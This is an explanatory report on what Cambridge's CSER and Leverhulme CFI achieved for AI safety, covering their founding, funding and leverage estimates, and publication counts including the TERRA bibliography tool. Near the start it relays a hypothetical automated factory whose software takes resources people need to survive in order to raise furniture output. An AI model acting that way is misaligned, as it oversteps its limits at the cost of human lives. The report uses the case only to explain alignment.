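# What Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence Achieved for AI Safety

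## The two centres and how their results can be judged

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012 to study threats to the survival of humanity, artificial intelligence (AI) among them. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10 million in 2015 to create CFI, which opened in October 2016 and works only on AI. The two were among the first university centres to research the long-term risks of AI, but both had wider purposes than AI safety, which makes their contribution to it hard to isolate.

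AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay, relayed an example from people worried about AI accidents. An automated factory has the simple goal of producing furniture, and its software finds that it can raise output enormously by taking over resources that people need to survive. The designers wanted furniture made within ordinary limits, but the goal they wrote down left those limits out. AI safety also includes evaluation, which is testing what a system can do and how it behaves, and AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. A rule requiring the furniture company to let outsiders test its software would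 be part of governance.

### The founding of CSER

Price and Tallinn met in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn had helped create the internet phone service Skype and now spent much of his time on the dangers of AI. He told Price he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had long argued that people should pay more attention to the ways their own technology might destroy them. Price thought he could be useful as a go-between and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

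The University of Cambridge announced the proposal for CSER on 25 November 2012. According to the Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), the centre would launch a year later. When the proposal was announced, CSER had its founders and a growing list of advisers from science, policy, law and computing, but no premises or long-term funding.

About nine months later, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) took CSER in and gave it administrative support. Seed money from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, grant applications and part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's working time. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an older Oxford group with the same concerns, and managed CSER from then on. The University of Cambridge wrote in *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* that the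 aim in these years was to develop a new science of existential risk, along with protocols for investigating and reducing risks from technology.

The founders' idea of existential risk was at first fairly narrow. In his essay, Price explained the term as catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technologies. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because he thought scientists had studied them comparatively well and they were probably smaller dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh later defined the term more broadly in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's early funders, as a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish, and his first example was an asteroid. This broader definition, which is the usual one in the field, also covers a future in which people survive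 but never recover what they lost.

People who agreed on the category of risk still ranked the risks within it differently. Rees gave most of his attention to biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that he feared designer bacteria and found the risk from AI far-fetched by comparison. Price had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. His own argument was more modest. He held that human intelligence accounts for human success, and that its level and shape are accidents of biology, set by such things as the width of the birth canal and the calories a body can spare. He thought technology would probably offer a way round these limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines that do the same things faster and better. Price saw no good reason to be confident that people would come through such a change in reasonable shape, so he concluded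 that someone ought to study it. This argument supports research under uncertainty without favouring alignment, governance or any other particular remedy, so a centre that started from it had reason to keep its subject wide.

### CFI and its wide remit

The Leverhulme Trust had invited universities to compete for large research centres, asking for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". It chose four, and the other three work on forensic science, new materials and climate change mitigation. CRASSH and CSER both played pivotal roles in Cambridge's bid, according to Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, helped develop it.

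Price became director of the new centre. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a specialist in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The philosopher Stephen Cave also led the centre and now holds Price's former title of academic director. CFI had partner groups, or "spokes", at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, where the AI researcher Stuart Russell was a collaborator. The Oxford spoke involved the Future of Humanity Institute. The University's more recent descriptions of CFI list only Imperial and Berkeley.

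The funder and the University described CFI's task slightly differently. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) said in its newsletter that CFI would develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI, while the University of Cambridge (2015) had promised work on opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". Ó hÉigeartaigh explained at the time that CFI would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and set those concerns in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence, responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. Ghahramani added that machines were already close to human ability at recognising images, translating and driving cars, so some of the effects were near.

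CFI also used its breadth to recruit researchers. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a notice for fellow philosophers of science, Price counted ten projects and called them the "root structure" of a new community, reaching out to researchers in many fields and connecting them to the problems of AI. The projects' subjects included aligning AI reliably with human values, the fairness of machine-learning systems, ways of making those systems' decisions understandable to people, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Each project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. A scholar of democracy or fiction could join without first accepting that machines might one day outwit humanity. Because the projects covered so many subjects, CFI's whole grant can't be counted as money for AI safety.

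### The centres in 2026

Both centres are now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the University launched in November 2023. The Institute also houses a third centre, for Human-Inspired AI, according to its *About* page. Cave and Anna Korhonen, a professor who directs that third centre, have co-directed the Institute.

Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became CSER's director in July 2023, according to the centre's *CSER new Director* (2023). S. M. Amadae succeeded him in March 2025 and was still director in mid-2026. She is a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. At CFI, Rachel Adams is executive director alongside Cave. She founded the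 Global Centre on AI Governance, which researches fair ways to use and govern AI.

The part of this structure closest to AI safety is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of the two centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it, and the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* still listed him as director in August 2026. Its researchers aim to identify which developments in AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, recommend ways to steer those effects and reduce the risks, and work with governments, companies and civil society to put the recommendations into practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work concerns the governance of the most advanced AI systems and their geopolitical consequences, including cooperation with research leaders in China. AI:FAR is thus mainly a governance programme, though it deals with the same advanced AI that worried Tallinn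 in 2011.

### From finished work to safer AI

Research centres produce papers, reports, meetings and trained people. None of these makes an AI system safer by itself. For a piece of work to do so, five things have to be true:

1. Someone at the centre did the work.
2. Someone else used it.
3. Something changed, such as a law, a company's practice or the direction of other people's research.
4. The change would not have come anyway.
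5. AI became safer as a result.

An invented case shows how the links differ. In 2019, a researcher at an imaginary centre publishes a report proposing that AI companies be required to notify a government office of serious accidents. A library catalogue is enough to prove that the report exists. In 2021, a civil servant cites it in a consultation paper, which shows that someone has used it. In 2023, parliament passes a law that sets up the office, which is a change in policy.

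The fourth link concerns the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the report (or, in other cases, without the grant or the centre), and it needs a different sort of evidence. If an engineers' association made the same proposal in 2018 and the minister had already settled on it, the law would have passed anyway and the report deserves little credit, however often officials cite it. If the report brought the law forward by a year, or persuaded the drafters to include small companies they had meant to exempt, it deserves credit for the year or the clause, but not for the office as a whole. Early drafts, dates and officials' recollections can help to establish which of these happened, but a citation alone cannot.

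The fifth link can fail even when the other four hold. The law prevents harm if companies send in useful notices and others repair the same fault in their own systems, but not if lawyers write notices so vague that no engineer can learn from them. Such work can also do damage, for instance if criminals learn from a detailed accident notice how to repeat the accident. Tallinn compared his and Price's project to wearing a seat belt, and Price granted that seat belts make sense but occasionally make things worse.

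Suppose, again for illustration, that each link after the first holds in half of the cases that reach it. Of sixteen reports, eight would be used, four would contribute to a change, two would contribute to a change that would not have happened otherwise, and one would make AI safer. A list of sixteen publications would then be very weak evidence of sixteen contributions to safety. But a missing citation does not prove that a piece of work had no effect, because officials seldom record which conversation changed their minds, and a student who leaves for a job at an AI company may have more influence than any paper.

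Institutions tend to describe their own results as though the later effects of their work were established. In *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, the University of Cambridge claims that CFI's research and lobbying have resulted in governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world introducing measures to improve AI governance. To support "resulted in", the University would have to show that the measures depended on CFI's work. Even that would not show that the measures made any AI system safer.

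### What the founders and the Trust wanted

A fair judgement also depends on what the centres' founders set out to do. Price wrote that he, Rees and Tallinn wanted to use the intellectual power of many gifted people to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good". By that standard CSER has to reach the fifth link, because scholarship reduces risk only if someone acts on it. But the founders had several dangers in mind, and they would have counted a lower risk from engineered disease as a success, just as they would a lower risk from AI. They also wanted to make the subject part of serious academic research. By about 2020 CSER listed three aims: to understand existential risk, to develop collaborative strategies for reducing it, and to foster a worldwide community of people working on it. AI was one of its four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment and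 the general management of extreme technological risk.

The Leverhulme Trust, by contrast, asked for fundamental research, described in its newsletter as lasting up to ten years. Its director, Gordon Marshall, called the new centres a major investment in "discovery-led research". That purpose can be met when scholars open up a new field and other scholars take it up, which requires only the first two links. Price's goal for CFI was more practical. He wanted researchers, technologists and policymakers to work together so that people would make the best of AI, but he never presented CFI as an alignment laboratory.

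Neither centre should therefore be judged only on its alignment research. CSER's founders did not promise alignment research specifically, and at CFI it was one subject among many. Governance work, training and building a research community all count towards AI safety if they lead to safer systems. But doing what a funder asked is a separate achievement. A good study of how novelists imagine robots may give the Leverhulme Trust what it hoped to pay for and still do nothing to make AI safer.

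## Financial records: what Tallinn's seed money led to

Jaan Tallinn started CSER with a gift of about $200,000. By the end of 2015, two much larger funders had promised the Cambridge centres more than $17 million, most of it from the Leverhulme Trust for CFI. Tallinn's gift was a smaller bargain than these figures suggest, because other people also helped to win the later money and the Trust would have spent its part on research anyway.

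### The size of the gift

The estimate of Tallinn's initial outlay, "close to $200,000", comes from Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (Winter 2018). The reporter had met Tallinn in Cambridge and printed totals for other groups he supported, so the number may well have come from Tallinn himself. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* confirms that a donation from Tallinn set up CSER, but gives no sum. He may also have given more before CSER won its first large grant. The estimate is reasonable, but any ratio based on it is approximate.

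This gift is separate from later grants of about the same amount. By June 2022, CSER had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process through which Tallinn does much of his later giving, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The SFF grants played no part in starting CSER, which already had researchers when it received them.

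### The search for research funding

Tallinn's gift was too small to pay for a research team. Part of it went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford to pay for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI could then hire part-time staff to take over some of his duties. Much of his work for CSER in its first years was raising money for research.

In January 2013, CSER and FHI made their first big funding application, to the European Research Council, a public funder of academic research. It was for a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Huw Price, Martin Rees, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI. The application got through the first two rounds but was rejected in the last. The grant would have paid for a full research team at CSER from spring 2014. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers instead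 started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page.

Two more donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, helped CSER through the gap. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies. *CSER funding update new sponsors* described their gifts as building on Tallinn's and listed what they would pay for over the coming year, including workshops and lectures, contact with the media, building a research network, and "grantwriting and fundraising". Wage and Elenowitz therefore paid for some of the same work as Tallinn and deserve part of the credit for any grants it produced.

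### The grants that followed

The first large award came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which gave CSER $2,744,668 for three years from October 2015, nearly fourteen times Tallinn's gift. The Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a project, directed by Price, that began from a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would require. The researchers would put parts of the model into practice and revise it according to what worked and what failed. The Foundation also expected scientific papers, advice on best practice and a larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood the problem. The project covered several technologies, but its description distinguished AI, which might take the power to do catastrophic harm out of human hands altogether, from biotechnology and other new techniques that might give that power to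 a few people.

The Foundation later gave another $1,606,435 for a project that ran from December 2019 to November 2022, this time with Rees as director. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the earlier project had been a pilot. The new one would forecast how global risks arise and affect one another, design policies for managing them, and find more people to use the results. Its examples of such risks were pandemics, the loss of biodiversity and the malicious use of AI. The second Templeton grant started fourteen months after the first ended, so CSER would have needed other money in between to keep the same people.

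The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, gave CSER $1 million. FLI's *University of Cambridge* states that this support allowed CSER to fund Matthew Connelly's post as director for five full years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director of his calibre. Grant records rarely state so directly what would have happened without the money, but this is a funder's summary of its own grant, which one would expect to be favourable. Connelly held the post for less than two of the five years.

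| Term or date | Funder | Centre | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 to September 2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | $2,744,668 | Develop and try out a model for managing extreme technological risks |
| Ten years, announced December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | CFI and its spokes | Up to £10 million (about $15 million) | Create a research field on the long-term impacts of AI |
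| December 2019 to November 2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | $1,606,435 | Forecast global risks, design policies and find users for the research |
| By July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | CSER | $1,000,000 | General support, including a five-year director's post |

The three grants to CSER total about $5.35 million, roughly 27 times the seed gift. Without CSER, there would have been no such projects and no director's post to fund. The Leverhulme grant was almost three times that total, but it went to a different centre, so its connection with Tallinn's gift needs more evidence.

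### Who won the Leverhulme grant

Accounts from those involved differ slightly on where the bid came from. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the work on the proposal was done at CSER. CSER's announcement the same day named both CSER and its host, CRASSH. The University's press release referred to a proposal that Cambridge had developed with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and quoted Price as saying that such an ambitious plan "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise".

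When the Leverhulme Trust reported the award in its newsletter, it named Price and the University of Cambridge but not CSER. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) also left CSER out and presented CFI as a collaboration between four universities. The School was FHI's parent organisation and had an interest in stressing Oxford's part. Neither omission is strong evidence against CSER's role, since a funder normally names the person and university responsible for a grant, whoever drafted the application.

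The partners contributed a good deal to the bid. Bostrom led the Oxford spoke, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. FHI dated from 2005 and, according to the Oxford Martin School, was the largest research institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. CSER, by contrast, had employed postdoctoral researchers for only about three months when the Trust's decision became public. It must have had little research of its own to show the Trust, so the bid must have relied mostly on the plan and the reputations of the people behind it.

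CSER's earlier fundraising probably helped the Leverhulme bid, because the partners had practice in applying for money together, some of it paid for by Tallinn's gift. Price and Bostrom had already planned a large project together for the European Research Council, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked in both their groups. By 2015 he and Bostrom were also leading the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge venture with money from FLI's grants programme for AI safety.

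CFI seems to have been more a joint venture than a spin-off from CSER, although much of the planning happened at CSER. CSER's executive director helped write the bid, one of its founders became CFI's director, and CFI took up CSER's interest in AI. But CSER said from the start that CFI would be a stand-alone centre, and CSER had not created CRASSH or the Oxford group.

### The division of the money

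The Trust promised each of its new centres "up to £10 million over 10 years". Price later described CFI's core funding as a ten-year grant of £10 million, which averages £1 million a year for work at four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts, at Cambridge, the three spokes and elsewhere. CFI would first look for an executive director, to start in October 2016, and most research posts would probably begin in April 2017.

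The Trust, Cambridge and Oxford did not break down the money by university in their announcements. Some of it certainly left Cambridge, because Bostrom said it would enable FHI to "significantly further scale up our own research", but he gave no amount. Even a table of payments to each university would only partly show who did what, because most of CFI's ten projects involved more than one institution.

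Without a breakdown of the grant, it is unclear how much of it to count when judging what the Cambridge centres did with their money. If Cambridge kept £6 million and passed on £4 million, for example, that judgement should leave out the £4 million and the research it paid for. Both still count towards what Tallinn's gift brought in, because the bid raised that money too. The Oxford and Berkeley shares may even have gone to work closer to alignment than much of what CFI did in Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term would be at CFI's core, but that describes an intention and does not show how the four universities spent the grant.

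### Funding after the ten-year term

If the ten-year grant ran from CFI's opening in October 2016, it ends in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped from the beginning to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. CFI now appears to rely on several smaller sources. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites individual donors and companies to support the centre.

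Other support comes through staff posts. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists Beryl Pong at CFI as a Future Leaders Fellow of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency. It also lists Christoph Winter as university assistant professor of law and AI, and Lucius Caviola at CFI with a similar title in social science. A university usually pays for such posts from its general budget, so they depend less on any one grant. The Institute also teaches master's and doctoral students, which gives Cambridge a reason to keep lecturers on after a research project ends.

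The evidence for one more grant is weak. village.do, an online directory of organisations and investors, lists $2.2 million to CFI from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator in March 2022. It records the grant as a start-up funding round and gives $2.2 million as CFI's total funding to date, which omits the Leverhulme award. Someone with access to the foundation's accounts could check the figure, but it is too uncertain to include in a total.

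These newer sources pay for particular people and projects. The more flexible Leverhulme grant let CFI's leaders plan ten projects at once and promise researchers that the centre would last a decade. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered that promise one of CFI's most important achievements, because it would help make the subject one where talented people could expect lasting careers.

### The leverage sum

Leverage is money from other funders that an early grant brought in and that would not otherwise have gone to the same purpose. The crudest way to estimate it is to divide the later grant by the earlier one. The Leverhulme award was worth just over $15 million at the time. By this estimate, each dollar of Tallinn's $200,000 brought in about $75 from the Trust.

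The ratio of 75 to 1 assumes that Cambridge had no chance of winning the grant without CSER. If the probability that the grant depended on CSER was *p*, the calculation becomes:

*leverage = p × $15,000,000 ÷ $200,000 = 75 × p*

If the probability is 20%, the gift accounts for an expected $3 million and the ratio falls to 15. If it is 70%, the gift accounts for an expected $10.5 million and the ratio is about 52. Both probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one, and people who know the same facts could reasonably disagree about it.

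The case for a high figure starts with the bid. Universities had to propose their own subjects to the Trust, so someone in Cambridge had to suggest a centre for AI and bring the partners together. CSER gave Ó hÉigeartaigh the job and the time to do so. Without CSER, Price, a philosopher, would have had an interest in the subject but no organisation working on it.

However, interest in AI risk was growing quickly by 2015. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research through FLI that January, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself credited FHI, FLI and Musk with preparing the way for CFI. Oxford already had a larger and older group and might have led its own bid. Price could also have worked directly with CRASSH and with Ghahramani, his later deputy. If any of these routes had led to a similar centre, much of the $15 million would have gone to the same purpose without CSER.

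A second uncertainty is whether CSER depended on Tallinn's money. Price and Rees were well known, and Wage and Elenowitz were willing to give soon afterwards, so the founders might have found another first donor. If the Leverhulme grant had a 70% chance of depending on CSER, and CSER had an 80% chance of depending on Tallinn's gift, the combined chance is 56%, and the ratio drops from 52 to 42. Some of Tallinn's influence also didn't depend on his money, since he had drawn Price into the subject before CSER existed.

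The amounts are also uncertain. If Tallinn, Wage and Elenowitz together gave $400,000 before the Trust made its award, the crude ratio for their combined gifts is 37.5. The Trust was also paying in pounds over ten years. At $1.30 to the pound, £10 million is worth $13 million, which lowers the crude ratio for Tallinn's gift alone to 65. These corrections matter less than whether the chance that the grant depended on CSER was 20% or 70%.

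Several contributors can each fairly claim credit for the same money. If the bid needed both CRASSH and CSER, the supporters of each could truthfully say that the whole grant would have been lost without their centre. Together they would be claiming $30 million of credit for a $15 million grant. The leverage ratio estimates how much funding would have been lost without Tallinn's gift, not his share of the credit.

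### What the Trust would have funded instead

Money that a first donation attracts from other funders has an opportunity cost, because those funders could have spent it elsewhere. The Leverhulme Trust awarded about £110 million for research and education in 2015. If Cambridge had not applied, the Trust would probably have given the £10 million to another centre in the same competition or spent it through one of its other programmes.

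The Trust's later choices suggest what such a centre might have studied. In its 2018 round it chose centres on wildfires, demographic science and biodiversity, each with up to £10 million over ten years, according to Research Professional News. It could also have supported individual researchers. For 2016 the Trust set aside about £10 million for its Early Career Fellowships and expected to fund more than 100. Each fellowship covers half the salary for a three-year research post, as well as some expenses. By funding CFI, the Trust may therefore have forgone about 100 fellowships for young researchers in fields such as history, chemistry and economics, or a centre on a subject such as wildfires.

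A full account of the benefit has to subtract the value of this other work. Suppose the grant had a 70% chance of depending on Tallinn's gift, and the research CFI displaced would have been 80% as valuable as CFI's. The net gain is then a fifth of the $10.5 million, or $2.1 million, which is about 10 times the gift. The net gain would be zero if the displaced research would have been equally valuable, and negative if it would have been better.

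The Leverhulme Trust had no commitment to reducing extreme risks from technology, and most of its money would otherwise have gone to other fields. Research on wildfires or demography, for example, would have contributed almost nothing to AI safety, so nearly all of CFI's work on AI safety counts as a gain for that field, though the rest of CFI's work does not. FLI's $1 million to CSER is less impressive as leverage than its size suggests, because FLI already worked on extreme risks from technology and would probably have given the money to another group with similar aims.

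## Publication counts: how much the centres published, and on what

CSER was one of a handful of groups whose researchers produced much of the work on existential risk, but most of the publications sampled below deal with catastrophe in general and only a few with AI. CFI always worked on AI, but its subjects ranged as far as democratic politics. Neither centre was among the largest producers of technical research on AI safety, although groups led by CFI's partners at Oxford and Berkeley were.

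### The centres' own lists

CSER counts more than thirty workshops on its *About us* page but gives no total for papers. The reports it prepared for its management board every few months, and then published, are a better record because they include a section on recent publications. In the first of these reports after September 2019, CSER listed six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports as highlights of the previous four months. At that pace it would produce about 18 of each in a year, but a single period is a weak basis for an annual figure.

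Some of CSER's output was editing. Adrian Currie, a postdoctoral researcher there, edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen papers. According to CSER, many of them began as talks at its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. Crediting CSER with all fifteen counts its organising as well as its research.

CFI's output is harder to count. The page for its collection in Cambridge's online research repository shows no recent submissions. AI:FAR has its own list of publications. The programme belongs to both centres, so adding their totals could count its papers twice.

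### The subjects of the papers

The six peer-reviewed papers in that report give a small sample of CSER's subjects. The table below puts each paper in one category, based on CSER's description of its main subject. Norms for AI researchers count as governance. "Another single risk" is for papers on one danger, such as disease, climate change, volcanoes or nuclear war. The last category is for papers about extreme risks as a group, or about how societies collapse and respond to disasters.

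| Category | Papers | Share | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 0% | None |
| Evaluation of AI systems | 0 | 0% | None |
| AI governance | 1 | 17% | Responsible norms for publishing AI research |
| AI ethics and culture | 0 | 0% | None |
| Another single risk | 0 | 0% | None |
| Extreme risk and disaster in general | 5 | 83% | A bibliography of catastrophic risk; methods for estimating it; the ethics of human extinction; the decline of the Roman Empire; disaster response policy |

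Six papers are too few to establish CSER's usual proportions, since AI's share would have doubled if one of the other five had been about AI. The policy reports from the same months also included one on how to define transformative AI (AI that would drastically change society), one mapping the governance of global catastrophic risk, and one on what drives such risk.

AI:FAR's researchers, by contrast, write mainly about advanced AI. The 2024 entries in the programme's *Academic papers* include a governance study of how international scientific bodies might assess AI's risks. Another paper covers the fundamental obstacles to making large language models, the systems behind chatbots, aligned and safe. The programme therefore contributed to alignment research, at least through joint papers.

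CFI's range was wider still. It worked on AI and democracy, and its *Completed Projects* also includes a project on the idea of value in science. Counting projects would not show what share of its publications each topic had, since some projects may lead to many more papers than others.

### How TERRA finds papers

*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020), one of the six papers in the table, describes a tool that CSER built for finding research. The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a free online bibliography, developed with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Shackelford and colleagues explained that it was needed because research on existential risk is scattered across fields such as climate science, philosophy and AI, and there is too much of it for a few people to read.

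TERRA combines human judgement with machine learning:

1. Each month, software searches Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "doomsday".
2. Volunteers read titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. To be relevant, it must be explicitly about a risk that could kill at least about 10 million people or end civilisation. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everyone qualifies, but a paper on the geological traces of an old impact does not.
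3. A neural network, a kind of machine-learning program, learns from these decisions. It converts the first 200 words of each abstract into numbers and calculates the probability that the publication is relevant.
4. The software emails volunteers the new publications that it predicts to be relevant. None of them enters the main bibliography until a person has assessed it.

By the end of August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person. Shackelford and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the screened publications that had abstracts and tested it on the other 20%. They measured its recall (the share of relevant papers it found) and its precision (the share of its selections that were relevant). A lower probability threshold raises recall but gives people more irrelevant papers to read.

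They then applied three thresholds to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed:

| Setting | Recall in the test | Precision in the test | Papers selected | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, people would have to read fewer than half of the new publications and would miss about 4% of the relevant ones. Shackelford and colleagues thought the network worked well for recommending papers, but they were more cautious about using it in a systematic review, which aims to include all the evidence on a question.

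The volunteers often disagreed, which makes the 96% less impressive. At least two people had assessed 5,961 of the publications. Among those that anyone considered relevant, average agreement was only 56%, so for roughly every person who marked a paper relevant, another marked it irrelevant. They agreed much more often on which papers to exclude. The network's recall measures how well it reproduced these decisions, and there was no more reliable standard to test it against.

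TERRA is also poorly suited to counting the two centres' AI work. Scopus has few books, and even Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* was missing. Papers on AI governance may not use the phrases TERRA searches for. The inclusion rules exclude publications about artistic or fictional works, which would rule out much of CFI's research on stories about intelligent machines. TERRA's contribution to AI safety is mostly indirect. CSER's *Machine Learning* page on the TERRA website offers a general bibliography and mentions an AI bibliography only as an example of those still to be announced.

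### Cambridge in the rankings

FJehn (2023), in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, used TERRA's data to rank researchers by the number of papers under their names. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, came first, and Émile Torres, formerly at CSER, came sixth. Luke Kemp, who came twelfth, was the only person in the top 25 whose affiliation at the time was CSER. The paper chosen to represent his work was about climate change.

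A commenter called Larks objected that such counts mostly reflect how people format and tag research. The counts ranked the University of Louisville as the fifth most productive organisation in existential risk, although only one of its researchers was in the top 25. FJehn replied that TERRA's labels came from many people and were a reasonable guide to what they considered part of the field. But he accepted that the data undercounted some researchers. TERRA had only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at Cambridge, because its search terms had apparently missed the rest. The totals for organisations overcounted papers, because they added up each researcher's papers and so counted a paper by two colleagues twice.

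A later, more systematic review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search, which included full texts where OpenAlex had them, found 3,437 documents. The researchers grouped documents that cited many of the same sources, removed groups they judged irrelevant, and kept 1,105 documents in ten subject clusters. Output grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI received the most attention, followed closely by climate change.

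Jehn and colleagues found many of the most prolific authors at four institutions: CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, FHI, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a catastrophe destroys crops. CFI was not among them. The review does not rank CSER because OpenAlex mostly records universities, not the centres inside them, so papers by a Cambridge climate scientist with no connection to CSER count toward the same total as papers by CSER staff.

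Some of the reviewers were insiders. According to the affiliations in Jehn and colleagues, three of the nine worked at CSER and two at ALLFED. The reviewers published their data and code, so others can check the counts, but their judgement helped decide which clusters belonged to the field.

The review also provides a second check on which subjects CSER studied. Its account of the field's foundations discusses five works from 2018 to 2022 whose lead authors had a CSER affiliation on the TERRA paper. They cover how to classify risks, how to estimate them, problems facing the field, climate change as a contributor to catastrophe, and TERRA itself. The account of AI research includes a paper on military uses of AI, led by Matthijs Maas, who also worked at CSER. These works are not a random sample, because the reviewers chose them partly for their citations and links to other research, but they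 resemble the six papers in the table. In this literature, CSER was best known for its work on extreme risk as a whole.

The most relevant count for AI safety alone is an older one, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), which collected research on the safety of transformative AI to help donors compare organisations. They tried to include every formal publication since 2016 from seventeen groups, including CSER and CFI, and found about 360. They divided these mainly into technical safety, such as alignment, and "meta safety", such as forecasting and governance. The largest contributors to technical safety were FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

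Nick Bostrom's FHI and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre overlapped with CFI's spokes, so some technical papers could count towards both CFI and a centre that produced many more of them. Crediting CFI with all of their papers would make it look like a leading alignment laboratory, but counting only papers written in Cambridge would leave out research that the Leverhulme grant may have helped fund.

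The database relied heavily on organisations to send in their publications. A machine-learning researcher complained that it included a paper with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted an earlier one by the same lead author that had four times as many citations. Riedel and Deibel could not explain why technical papers from the seventeen groups fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data. The database is still reasonable evidence that Cambridge was not a major centre of technical work in those years, because the groups it listed as largest had the most alignment researchers.

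### One paper counted several ways

The TERRA paper is a good example of how much depends on the method of counting. It has 24 authors, and ten of them give CSER as an affiliation. Seven of the ten also give another institution or department. If every institution gets full credit for a joint paper, CSER has one publication. If each author gets an equal share, CSER has 10 ÷ 24, or 0.42 of a publication. Dividing each author's share equally between that person's affiliations reduces CSER's part further:

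*(3 × 1 + 5 × ½ + 2 × ⅓) ÷ 24 = 0.26*

Even this figure does not measure the work each person did, because the project offered authorship to anyone who screened at least 500 publications. An affiliation also does not show who paid the author. William Sutherland, for instance, listed affiliations with Cambridge's Department of Zoology, CSER and a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College.

Combining different institutions' lists can also lead to double counting. CSER, ALLFED and Harvard's Belfer Center all list the TERRA paper, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) reprints it as a chapter, so combining the three lists and adding the book would count it four times. Its year varies too, because *Futures* put it online in December 2019 and included it in the volume for February 2020.

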